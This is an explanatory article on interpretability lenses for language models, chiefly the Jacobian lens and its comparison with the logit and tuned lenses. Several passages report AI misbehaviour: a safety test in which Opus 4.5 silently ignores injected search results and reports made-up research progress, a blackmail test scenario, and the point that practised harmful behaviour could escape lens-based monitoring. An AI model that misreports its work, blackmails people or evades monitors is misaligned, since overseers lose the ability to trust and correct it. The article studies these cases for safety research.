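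The shortcut was meant to save computation by letting the model stop at an early layer once the prediction is good enough. With 95 percent accuracy required, it saved a further 7.9 percent of GPT-2's layers compared with stopping early without it. A follow-up, *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024), makes the shortcut much smaller by passing the state through a bottleneck with 1 percent of its dimensions. For the largest GPT-2, this would need 51,200 weights instead of 2.6 million.

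Both methods predict what the model will output at the current position. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a hidden state also contains information about later tokens. For instance, GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the question was whether "York" could already be recovered from the hidden state at "in". One of the paper's methods used a linear map to predict the final-layer state at the following position from the hidden state. Another inserted the hidden state into a separate run of the same model, at the end of a short prompt made of trained vectors, and let the remaining layers decode it.

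The trained prompt worked best. It recovered the token after next in over 48 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a simple model based on pairs of adjacent tokens. When the model was over 90 percent confident in its next token, accuracy rose to 95 percent. The comparison with the linear map is uneven, however, because the separate run receives "New" before it produces "York", while the map has only the hidden state. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy peaked at the last layer for the next token but in the middle layers for later tokens. The middle layers therefore contain information about later tokens that a lens aimed at the next token is not designed to show.

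### Why a good predictor hides the steps

The "Paris" and "Rome" example shows how a correction can hide a change in the model's answer. Suppose that the later layers add (−6, 6) in every context. Training can then reach a perfect score by setting b_ℓ to (−6, 6) and leaving A_ℓ as the identity. This turns the halfway state (7, 1) into (1, 7), and the tuned lens gives "Rome" 47 percent, exactly as the model does. The reader can no longer see that the halfway state favoured "Paris".

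Intermediate concepts disappear for a similar reason. Suppose a hidden state contains both "Mars" and the fact that the question is about a colour, and the model is certain to answer "red". A lens that gives "Mars" and "red" 50 percent each has a KL divergence of 1 bit, while a lens that gives "red" 100 percent has a divergence of 0. Training therefore lowers the probability the lens gives "Mars", however clearly the hidden state represents it.

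The average divergence is lowest when the reading for a hidden state equals the average of the model's final outputs over all contexts that produce that state. An affine map can only approximate this ideal. A lens that reached it would show an intermediate concept only to the extent that the model was about to output it. Its readings would also include predictions of things the model hadn't yet computed. For example, if a state revealed only that the answer will be a colour, the ideal reading would rank colours by how often the model goes on to output them.

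The causal check by Belrose and colleagues doesn't rule this out. A translator might use the "Mars" direction as evidence for "red". Removing that direction would then change both the lens's reading and the model's answer, and the lens would score well without ever showing "Mars". The correlation of 0.89 is evidence that the lens relies on directions the model uses, but not that its words describe what those directions represent. Barez and colleagues similarly describe the tuned lens as showing what a model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing.

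*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper numbers the model's layers by depth from 0 to 100. On a two-step question with the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens's top reading was "red" from layer 38 onward. The paper's own gradient-based lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" before "red", but only in the upper layers. At some layers the tuned lens also listed "Mars", but ranked it below predictions of the output. On a protein sequence, the tuned lens showed the next letter, and on a poem it showed whitespace.

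Gurnee and colleagues think this happens because the tuned lens is "too good at its job", inferring from early signals what type of token is coming and then reporting the most likely token of that type. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem and were promoting a competing lens, so the examples don't show how often the problem occurs. But it is to be expected given the training objective, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats the criticism, describing the objective as correlational rather than causal.

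If they are right, "red" at layer 38 could be the lens's default output when the answer is a colour, and may not come from "Mars". Asking the same question about a blue planet would help to distinguish the two, since a lens that still gave "red" at layer 38 would be producing its default. This possibility casts doubt on a common reading of tuned-lens results. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents them as evidence that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. The results show that the answer becomes predictable earlier, but it would take a test such as activation patching to determine whether the model has retrieved the fact by then.

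Results from a related method suggest that fitting a lens to the model's output doesn't always hide intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens", which represents a word by the average hidden state just before the model outputs it, relative to the averages for other words. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept, which they attribute to the similarity between the two methods. Yet on two-step questions with single-token intermediate concepts, it found the concept about as often as their gradient-based lens did.

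### What the translator learns in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the tuned lens's advantage in early layers is partly an illusion. Over the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens and the logit lens assigned almost the same direction to each token, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical directions). Their readings still differed substantially, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed b_ℓ from the tuned lens.

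So in these layers A_ℓ does almost nothing, and the better predictions come from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. A constant can improve predictions without decoding anything, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that are common in the output. The logit lens can underrate such tokens by 4 to 5 bits, so correcting this may improve predictions a lot. Lower perplexity at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has begun to compute the answer. A lens with b_ℓ but no A_ℓ, which Belrose and colleagues describe as an intermediate step in their derivation, would be a useful control. Only a further improvement from adding A_ℓ would show that the translator had learned to decode the state differently.

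This may not hold for every model. The shortcuts of Yom Din and colleagues have no constant term, yet in the early layers of GPT-2 their top token matched the model's final choice 28 to 45 percent of the time. The matrix itself seems to contribute meaningfully to the predictions in those layers.

### When the tuned lens is still the best choice

The tuned lens remains the best choice for following how a model's output develops across layers. Gurnee and colleagues found it of little use for intermediate concepts, but they report that it was the best predictor of Sonnet 4.5's output at every depth. It can also be used to count how many layers a model needs before its top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared this count with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same question, which they used as a measure of difficulty. The correlation was stronger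 with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tests. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

Recent studies use the tuned lens in this way. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) follows the original training recipe of 250 steps and reports logit lens results alongside tuned lens results, so readers can see what the training adds. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies both lenses to models of protein sequences and measures how close each layer is to the final prediction. Neither use depends on identifying intermediate concepts.

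Tuned-lens readings can be more accurate than the output they are trained to imitate. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested models on sequences from random processes whose true next-token probabilities are known. Readings at intermediate layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output was. Belrose and colleagues had earlier found that when prompts to BLOOM and GPT-Neo contained wrong examples, early readings were often more accurate than the final answer. Later layers could be making a good prediction worse, or the improvement could come from the lens's training, because averaging the outputs of many similar contexts removes some of their errors.

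The newer trained lenses mostly keep the same objective. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026), for example, adapts the method to Indian languages but still trains each translator to reproduce the final output, so it probably skips intermediate steps too.

For some purposes the extra training brings no benefit. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used lens readings to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question was correct. They tried both lenses on three Llama models and two sets of questions, and the logit lens did slightly better in all six comparisons. On Llama 3 8B, for example, it scored 0.79 against the tuned lens's 0.78 on one set and 0.80 against 0.77 on the other, on the same scale as the injection table. They did not test the tuned lens on their Gemma and Qwen models because nobody had published translators for them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also found no sign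 that switching to a tuned lens significantly changed its results, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed.

The tuned lens can also do worse than the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both on models that combine a language model with an image encoder, at the positions that hold pieces of an image. The tuned lens improved interpretability by 1.8 percentage points in one model and reduced it in the other three. In the model where the logit lens had worked best, training helped in the early layers but lowered the score by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. The translators were trained on only about 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than in the original recipe, so more data might have helped. The training objective may also be wrong for this task, since the model's output at an image position need not describe that part of the image.

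## Can the model's own gradients supply the translation?

The tuned lens learns its translation by imitating the model's output, so it tends to skip the steps in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by a team at Anthropic in July 2026, proposes using the model's own gradients instead. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes to a hidden state would change the final hidden states, averages these effects over many texts, and uses the average in place of the layers that the logit lens leaves out.

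### From small changes to a lens

The Jacobian of a function with several inputs and outputs is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (xy, x + 3y) has a Jacobian with rows (y, x) and (1, 3). At the point (2, 5), raising x by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.05 and the second by 0.01. At (2, 1), the same change raises the first output by only 0.01. The Jacobian of a nonlinear function therefore depends on the input. Transformers are nonlinear, so their Jacobians depend on the prompt and the position, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out.

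For the lens, the inputs are the entries of the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and the outputs are the entries of the final hidden state at position t′. This second position can be t itself or any later one, because attention heads carry information forward. Averaging over prompts and over both positions gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here E stands for the average. The lens multiplies the hidden state by this matrix and then applies the model's usual closing operations:

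softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this lens is the same as the logit lens. J_ℓ is close to the identity in the last few layers, so the two lenses agree there.

The matrix also corrects the reading in the "cat" and "dog" example. The later layers turn every state (x, y) into (−y, x), so the Jacobian has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) in every context. A tuned lens would learn the same rotation, so the reading is again "dog".

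The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens give different answers in the "Paris" and "Rome" example. Suppose again that the later layers add (−6, 6) in every context. This addition doesn't depend on the hidden state, so it doesn't affect the derivative, and J_ℓ is the identity. The Jacobian lens therefore gives "Paris" for the halfway state (7, 1), whereas the tuned lens learns the constant and gives "Rome". Because the Jacobian lens has no constant term, it can't produce a default answer unrelated to the hidden state. The missing constant also makes it a poor predictor of the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it predicted the output worse than even the logit lens through most of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

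Each token now has a direction at each layer, which is its row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. In the earlier example, the direction is (0, −1) for "cat" and (1, 0) for "dog". A token's logit is the inner product of its direction with the hidden state, divided by the scale from the final normalization. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for RMSNorm, where the direction must also include the normalization's learned weight for each dimension.

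This derivation has a gap, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the matrix by the whole hidden state. For example, a unit in a later layer might output zero until its input exceeds 3, and then output the excess. At an input of 1 its derivative is zero, so the Jacobian shows no effect, although raising the input to 5 would produce an output of 2. Averaging helps a little, because in other contexts the input is above 3 and the derivative is 1. But the result is still a linear summary of a nonlinear process, and only interventions can show whether the model uses the directions it gives.

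### Why the average matters

One could calculate the Jacobian on just the prompt under study and skip the averaging. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this would mix up the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in one particular context.

Suppose researchers push a hidden state one unit along some direction in ten contexts. In one, a question about how many legs a spider has, the push raises the logit of "eight" by 2. In six of the others, such as a story about a cellar or a list of household pests, it raises the logit of "spider" by 1. The push has no other effects. The Jacobian from the question alone would label the direction "eight". Averaged over all ten contexts, the effect is 0.2 on "eight" and 0.6 on "spider", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

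The label depends on the choice of texts. If five of the ten contexts had been questions about legs and the other five had raised "spider", the averages would be 1 for "eight" and 0.5 for "spider", and the label would be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues used text resembling the model's pretraining data. They also tried restricting the mix of texts and leaving out some positions, but found no meaningful improvement. However, He and colleagues found that lenses fitted on English text and lenses fitted on Chinese text gave different readings of the same hidden states.

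Gurnee and colleagues credit the idea of averaging Jacobians to Hernandez and colleagues, who averaged them over a handful of examples to obtain a linear map for a single relation. For instance, their map for the instrument a musician plays produces "trumpet" from the model's representation of "Miles Davis". The Jacobian lens applies the same approximation to the whole path from a hidden state to the output, so it doesn't require choosing a relation first.

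The average also covers later positions, which helps explain why the lens can find intermediate concepts. In a text about spiders, "spider" is rarely the next token, but the model may well write it within the next few sentences. If a state makes the word more likely at any of those positions, that effect counts toward the average. However, the calculation takes the derivatives on a fixed sequence of tokens, a limit that *REVEAL* (2026) makes explicit. It measures how a change would shift predictions at later positions in that text, but not how the change could lead the model to write a different word, which would then alter everything after it.

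### The calculation and its cost

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. For each sequence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model and store the hidden states at every layer and position.
2. Choose one dimension of the final hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Calculate the gradient of this sum with respect to every stored hidden state. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all layers at once.
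4. Average the gradients over positions. The result is one row of J_ℓ for each layer.
5. Repeat for every other dimension.

Averaging the matrices over the 1,000 sequences gives the lens. Step 2 sums the effects over later positions, while the formula averages them. This makes no practical difference, because the final normalization removes any constant factor. If every pair of positions counts equally, that factor is 64.5 for sequences of 128 tokens. Positions before t don't need to be excluded either. As *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes, a change at one position can't affect earlier ones, so those terms are zero.

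The method needs only 128,000 tokens of text, about one five-hundredth of what the standard recipe for the tuned lens uses. Even fewer would do, since Gurnee and colleagues found an advantage over the other lenses with as few as ten sequences. But using less text doesn't mean using less computation. In the largest GPT-2, whose hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, using all 128,000 tokens would require 1,600 backward passes over each sequence, or about 205 million tokens passed backward through the model.

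In practice, each backward pass handles many dimensions at once. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines with about 950 billion parameters. The model's hidden states have 6,144 dimensions, and the fit handled 64 of them per backward pass, so each of the 250 prompts needed 96 passes.

Random combinations of dimensions can be used to estimate the Jacobian with less computation. This method gives every dimension a random sign and calculates the gradient of the signed sum, which equals the sum of the Jacobian's rows with those signs. In a model with two dimensions, signs of (+, +) give row 1 plus row 2, and signs of (+, −) give row 1 minus row 2. The average of the two results is row 1, because row 2 cancels. With more dimensions the cancellation is only approximate, but it improves with more draws. *jspace-lenses*, a set of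 lenses for two open models, uses 32 such combinations for Qwen2.5-7B, where the exact method would need a separate gradient for each of 3,584 dimensions.

All this happens once per model, and applying the finished lens then takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 open models, the largest of which is Llama 70B.

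### Variants of the recipe

The recipe leaves several choices open, and Gurnee and colleagues tested the main ones on Sonnet 4.5.

They usually measured the effect on the hidden state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the readings. They suspect that the last layer mostly fine-tunes next-token probabilities and contains less of the meaning.

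Another choice is whether to count changes in attention. A small change to a hidden state can alter both the information a later head collects and the positions it attends to. The standard lens counts both effects. A variant holds the attention weights fixed, so the derivative includes only changes in the information the heads move.

A lens can also count effects at only some positions. A lens that counts only effects at the same position, with attention between positions switched off, is conceptually closest to the logit lens. Another variant counts only effects on later positions, which isolates what a hidden state makes available to the rest of the text.

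Finally, some texts and positions produce far larger derivatives than others and can dominate an average. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried medians, and tried leaving out outliers and the first few positions of each sequence.

The variants gave fairly similar results. Stopping before the last layer and taking the mean was slightly better at recovering known intermediate concepts, while fixing the attention weights sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output. This similarity is reassuring because a method that worked with only one combination of settings might be working by accident. Other researchers have since changed the gradient calculation itself. *U-Space* (2026), for example, uses an "R-Lens" fitted on the same data as a Jacobian lens but with a different backward pass.

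### Readings from the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, repeats the test on a much smaller model, the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, and later layers give body parts such as "legs" and "claws". This is only one prompt, chosen as an illustration, but it shows the expected difference. The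 logit lens gives candidates for the next word, while the Jacobian lens gives words that the model might use at some point in such a text.

A sum with two intermediate results is a more demanding test, because the order of the steps is known. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which required calculating 21 and then 42. In the first third of the layers, the lens showed none of the three numbers. They then rose through the ranking together and separated at about layer 71 (on the paper's scale from 0 to 100). The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 took first place only in the final layers. In activation patching, the numbers affected the output at the same depths as in the lens readings. Since all three rose together first, a number's presence somewhere in the ranking doesn't show that the model has finished calculating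 it.

The readings can be unrelated to the text at their position. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers. In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. Gurnee and colleagues found that this switch happens generally, so readings from those layers mostly show the next token.

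The lens can help check a model's behaviour. During one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research, and the tester returned invented results in which the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them without comment and reported made-up research progress. As the model read the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, which it did not mention in its reply. No intervention tested this explanation.

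### Separating overlapping words

A ranked list is often repetitive, because related words have similar directions. The largest GPT-2 would also have 50,257 directions in a space of only 1,600 dimensions, so the same hidden state can be written as a sum of them in many ways.

Gurnee and colleagues deal with this through sparse decomposition, which approximates the hidden state by adding a small number of directions, without subtracting any. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.96, −0.28) for "spiders" and (0, 1) for "legs", and the state is (3, 2). The inner products are 3 for "spider", 2.32 for "spiders" and 2 for "legs", so the top two words in the ranking mean nearly the same thing.

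A decomposition into two directions starts with the best match, "spider", and subtracts 3 times its direction, which leaves (0, 2). This remainder has an inner product of −0.56 with "spiders" and 2 with "legs", so the second word is "legs". The state is exactly 3 times "spider" plus 2 times "legs", so this pair describes it better than the two top-ranked words do.

The match is only partial for real hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues usually allowed up to 25 directions, about the number that seemed to be active at once in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. These directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance of the hidden states after subtracting what random directions would explain, so most of what a hidden state contains never appears in a reading.

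Gurnee and colleagues call this small part the "J-space" and argue that it resembles the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a limited store of information that many specialised processes can use. According to Anthropic's summary of the evidence, when researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

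### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses a concept that appears in a reading, Gurnee and colleagues exchange it for another. This procedure, the coordinate swap, changes a hidden state only along the directions of the two concepts. If v_s is the direction of the original concept and v_t that of its replacement, the steps are

V = [v_s v_t]

c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

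Here V is a matrix whose columns are the two directions, and its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amounts of the two directions that best reproduce h. The vector c contains those amounts, and σ swaps them.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the directions can overlap. Let "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the hidden state be (3.6, 0.8, 5). The pseudoinverse gives the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the state as 3 and 1, since 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 0.8, 0). The inner products are 3.6 and 2.8, which makes the amounts look nearly equal, because each inner product also includes a contribution from the other direction. Swapping the two amounts gives 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.8, 2.4, 0). The new state is (2.8, 2.4, 5), with the third entry unchanged because both directions are zero there.

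When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position in the question about web-spinning animals, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. This is much stronger evidence than the reading alone, because it shows that later layers use something along the "spider" direction to look up the number of legs.

A swap could also change the answer directly, without affecting any intermediate step, if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", and "ant" some of the direction for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers themselves, starting at different layers. If the intermediate directions merely contained the answers, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, as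 one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The procedure also works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model had been choosing its words to fit a planned ending.

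Swaps sometimes fail, mostly when the original concept's direction was weak. Doubling a swap's strength helps in some cases, but Neuronpedia reports that it was easy to overdo swaps in smaller models, where changing fewer layers worked better.

### What the lens misses

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only return single tokens. In one test scenario, an AI assistant finds emails it could use to blackmail an executive, and the lens shows "black", the first piece of "blackmail". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, which the reader has to put together. A concept may not show up at all if no token names it, even if the model represents it with a direction of its own.

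The words also come without structure. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the spider has eight legs or whether there are eight spiders. This can matter a great deal in safety work, where "user", "deceive" and "model" could mean that the model suspects the user of deceiving it or that it plans to deceive the user.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to decode what is there. These layers are the furthest from the output, so a linear approximation of everything in between is likely to be least accurate for them.

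One experiment suggests that the boundary partly reflects a real change in the model. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the name of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They then measured how close the hidden state was to each country's normal state, without using the lens. In the early layers, the state shifted gradually as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38, where the lens's output also becomes readable, the state stayed close to one country or the other and flipped abruptly between them. But the early layers could still contain words in a form that the lens can't decode.

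Even in the middle layers, some readings make no sense. The cause could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that the researchers fail to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens, which makes it hard to judge how selective the published examples are.

The most serious limit is that some computations don't go through these directions at all. Models can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires tracking the character count. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage in this way, the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. The model has the count in both cases, but the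 lens shows it only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

The Jacobian lens also has the basic problem that a readable word may play no part in the task at hand. With a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was continuing the passage or naming a famous author who wrote in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This can happen even though the lens's directions come from causal effects, because those effects are averaged over other texts and may be zero in any given prompt.

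The line-break result is the more worrying of the two for anyone who wants to monitor a model. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer shows up in the lens, so finding no suspicious words there is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

### Extending the lens to longer words and phrases

Giving "blackmail" its own Jacobian direction isn't straightforward. The model has to write "black" before the rest, so the probability of the whole word depends on a token it hasn't yet produced, and the lens doesn't differentiate through the choice of that token. Gurnee and colleagues propose two workarounds, both of which replace the gradient.

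The first is the template lens. They took a list of about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each one that end just before the word would naturally appear. For each layer, they averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of these passages. If μ_w is the average for word w, μ the average for all words and Σ the covariance of the hidden states, the word's direction is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

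The small constant λ keeps the inverse stable, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot whatever the word is. For example, suppose the average for "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (5, 2), and the variances of the two dimensions are 100 and 1. With λ close to zero and no correlation between the dimensions, the direction is (0.05, 2). The larger difference almost disappears because 5 is small for a dimension that typically varies by 10.

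There is a mathematical reason to expect such directions to resemble those of the Jacobian lens. Stein's lemma states that, if the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the average gradient of a function can be calculated from the function's values alone:

E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)]

If g is the probability that the model continues with w, the left side is roughly what the Jacobian lens measures, and the right side is roughly the template. Real hidden states aren't normally distributed, and the continuation depends on more than one hidden state, so this argument is a motivation rather than a proof, and Gurnee and colleagues treat it that way.

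The template lens did find longer words. It decoded "blackmail" directly and ranked "photosynthesis" first on a question that required the concept, where the Jacobian lens gave only "phot". Swapping its directions can also change the model's answers. The model normally answered "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but it answered "German" after the Tchaikovsky direction was swapped for the Beethoven one.

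Like the tuned lens, the method tends to jump to the answer, but it also has other faults. A few words ranked near the top on many unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them from the list. Even when the model's next word was on the list, it ranked in the top ten at the final layer only 67 percent of the time. Someone also has to choose the list in advance, and each word on it takes a few hundred runs of the model.

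The oracle lens removes the need for a list by training two more models. The reconstructor learns to turn any phrase into a template direction. The oracle receives a hidden state and proposes several phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of those phrases' directions comes close to the hidden state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the combined directions explained 31 percent of the variance after a similar rescaling of the dimensions.

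The resulting phrases can express relations that a list of words can't. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". For code with a bug, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the mistake. At most positions its phrases resemble a continuation of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they are often comments on the situation.

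A model that produces phrases can also produce false ones. Gurnee and colleagues think this risk is lower here than with methods that train both models together, because the reconstructor stays fixed while the oracle learns. The two models therefore can't develop a private code in which a false phrase produces the right hidden state. The oracle could still find a misleading phrase whose direction happens to fit, and its phrases leave 69 percent of the variance unexplained, so they could omit a lot.

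## Which lens reads intermediate steps best, and do the results replicate?

Most of the evidence that the Jacobian lens works better than the alternatives comes from the team that invented it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares it with the logit lens and the tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude models, and the Jacobian lens does best on every test except predicting the next token. Outsiders don't have access to Claude's hidden states, so they have tested the lens on open models instead, and their results only partly agree with the paper's.

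### Six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate concept in advance: multihop (facts that take several steps), association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each concept was a single token, and they looked for it at one chosen position in each prompt.

A lens recovers a concept "at k" if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts it recovers. To get one score per lens, Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Suppose there are two concepts, k runs from 1 to 100, and the concepts' best ranks across layers are 1 and 10. Then pass@k is 0.5 for k below 10 and 1 from k = 10 onward. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is halfway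 between 1 and 100, so the score is 0.75.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. The researchers read the hidden state in those two sets at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept, so a lens trained to predict that token was bound to do poorly.

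The score doesn't penalise wrong words, so a lens gets full credit for ranking the concept first at one layer, even if its readings at every other layer are nonsense. This also favours lenses whose readings vary with depth over the tuned lens, which tends to repeat one prediction across layers.

In another respect, the score may be unfair to the Jacobian lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he points out that intermediate concepts probably remain in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens works well. The logit lens can score a hit in those late layers even though someone reading the middle layers with it would have missed the concept.

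### Removing and swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also compared how much the directions from each lens affect the model's output. They removed the direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured how much the output changed, using KL divergence. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction had about twice the effect of removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's.

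This comparison slightly favors the Jacobian lens. That lens builds its directions from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a change, so one would expect the directions to have large effects whether or not they are labeled correctly. The comparison does show that the other lenses' directions have some effect. Barez and colleagues say the logit lens and tuned lens are of little use for interventions, which seems too harsh if their effect is half as large as the Jacobian lens's.

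Swaps are a better test because the output has to change to one particular answer. Gurnee and colleagues took 50 two-step factual prompts and exchanged each intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind. A swap succeeded only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fit the new concept. With the Jacobian lens, swaps succeeded on 54 percent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

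Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether one direction works for many questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the answer whether the prompt asks for the capital, the language or the continent. They used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and twelve swaps per question. Of the 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They suggest the model may handle small numbers without these directions, or may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

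Their most convincing test started with directions that didn't come from the lens. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-step prompts, they averaged the hidden states over other prompts that implied the same concept, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a part that 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reproduce, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of prompts, about the same as swapping the lens's own directions (60 percent). Swapping the much larger remainder worked on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the small part at its original value. The model therefore seems to rely mainly on the part of the hidden state that the lens can read to answer these questions.

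### Where the lenses agree

The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, probably because it averages over later positions, so a word the model might write two sentences from now competes with the word it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues don't count this against their lens, because they never meant it to predict the output. That is reasonable, but it means nobody can use next-token accuracy to check whether a Jacobian lens works.

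The choice of lens matters most in the middle of the model. In the noisy first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the three lenses almost never agreed on the top token. Between layers 38 and 58 (on the scale from 0 to 100), the cosine similarity between the Jacobian lens's directions and the logit lens's rose from near 0 to about 0.7. The top tokens still rarely matched in these layers, and the Jacobian lens most often showed concepts that the logit lens missed there.

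From layer 62 to layer 92, the logit lens caught up with the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens kept showing the eventual output. Switching from the logit lens to the Jacobian lens therefore gains little for someone who reads only the upper layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice and say they have learned nothing from the tuned lens that they didn't learn from the other two.

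### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions of each, where the hidden states were unusually large. They had to write new prompts suited to the model and didn't spend long improving them.

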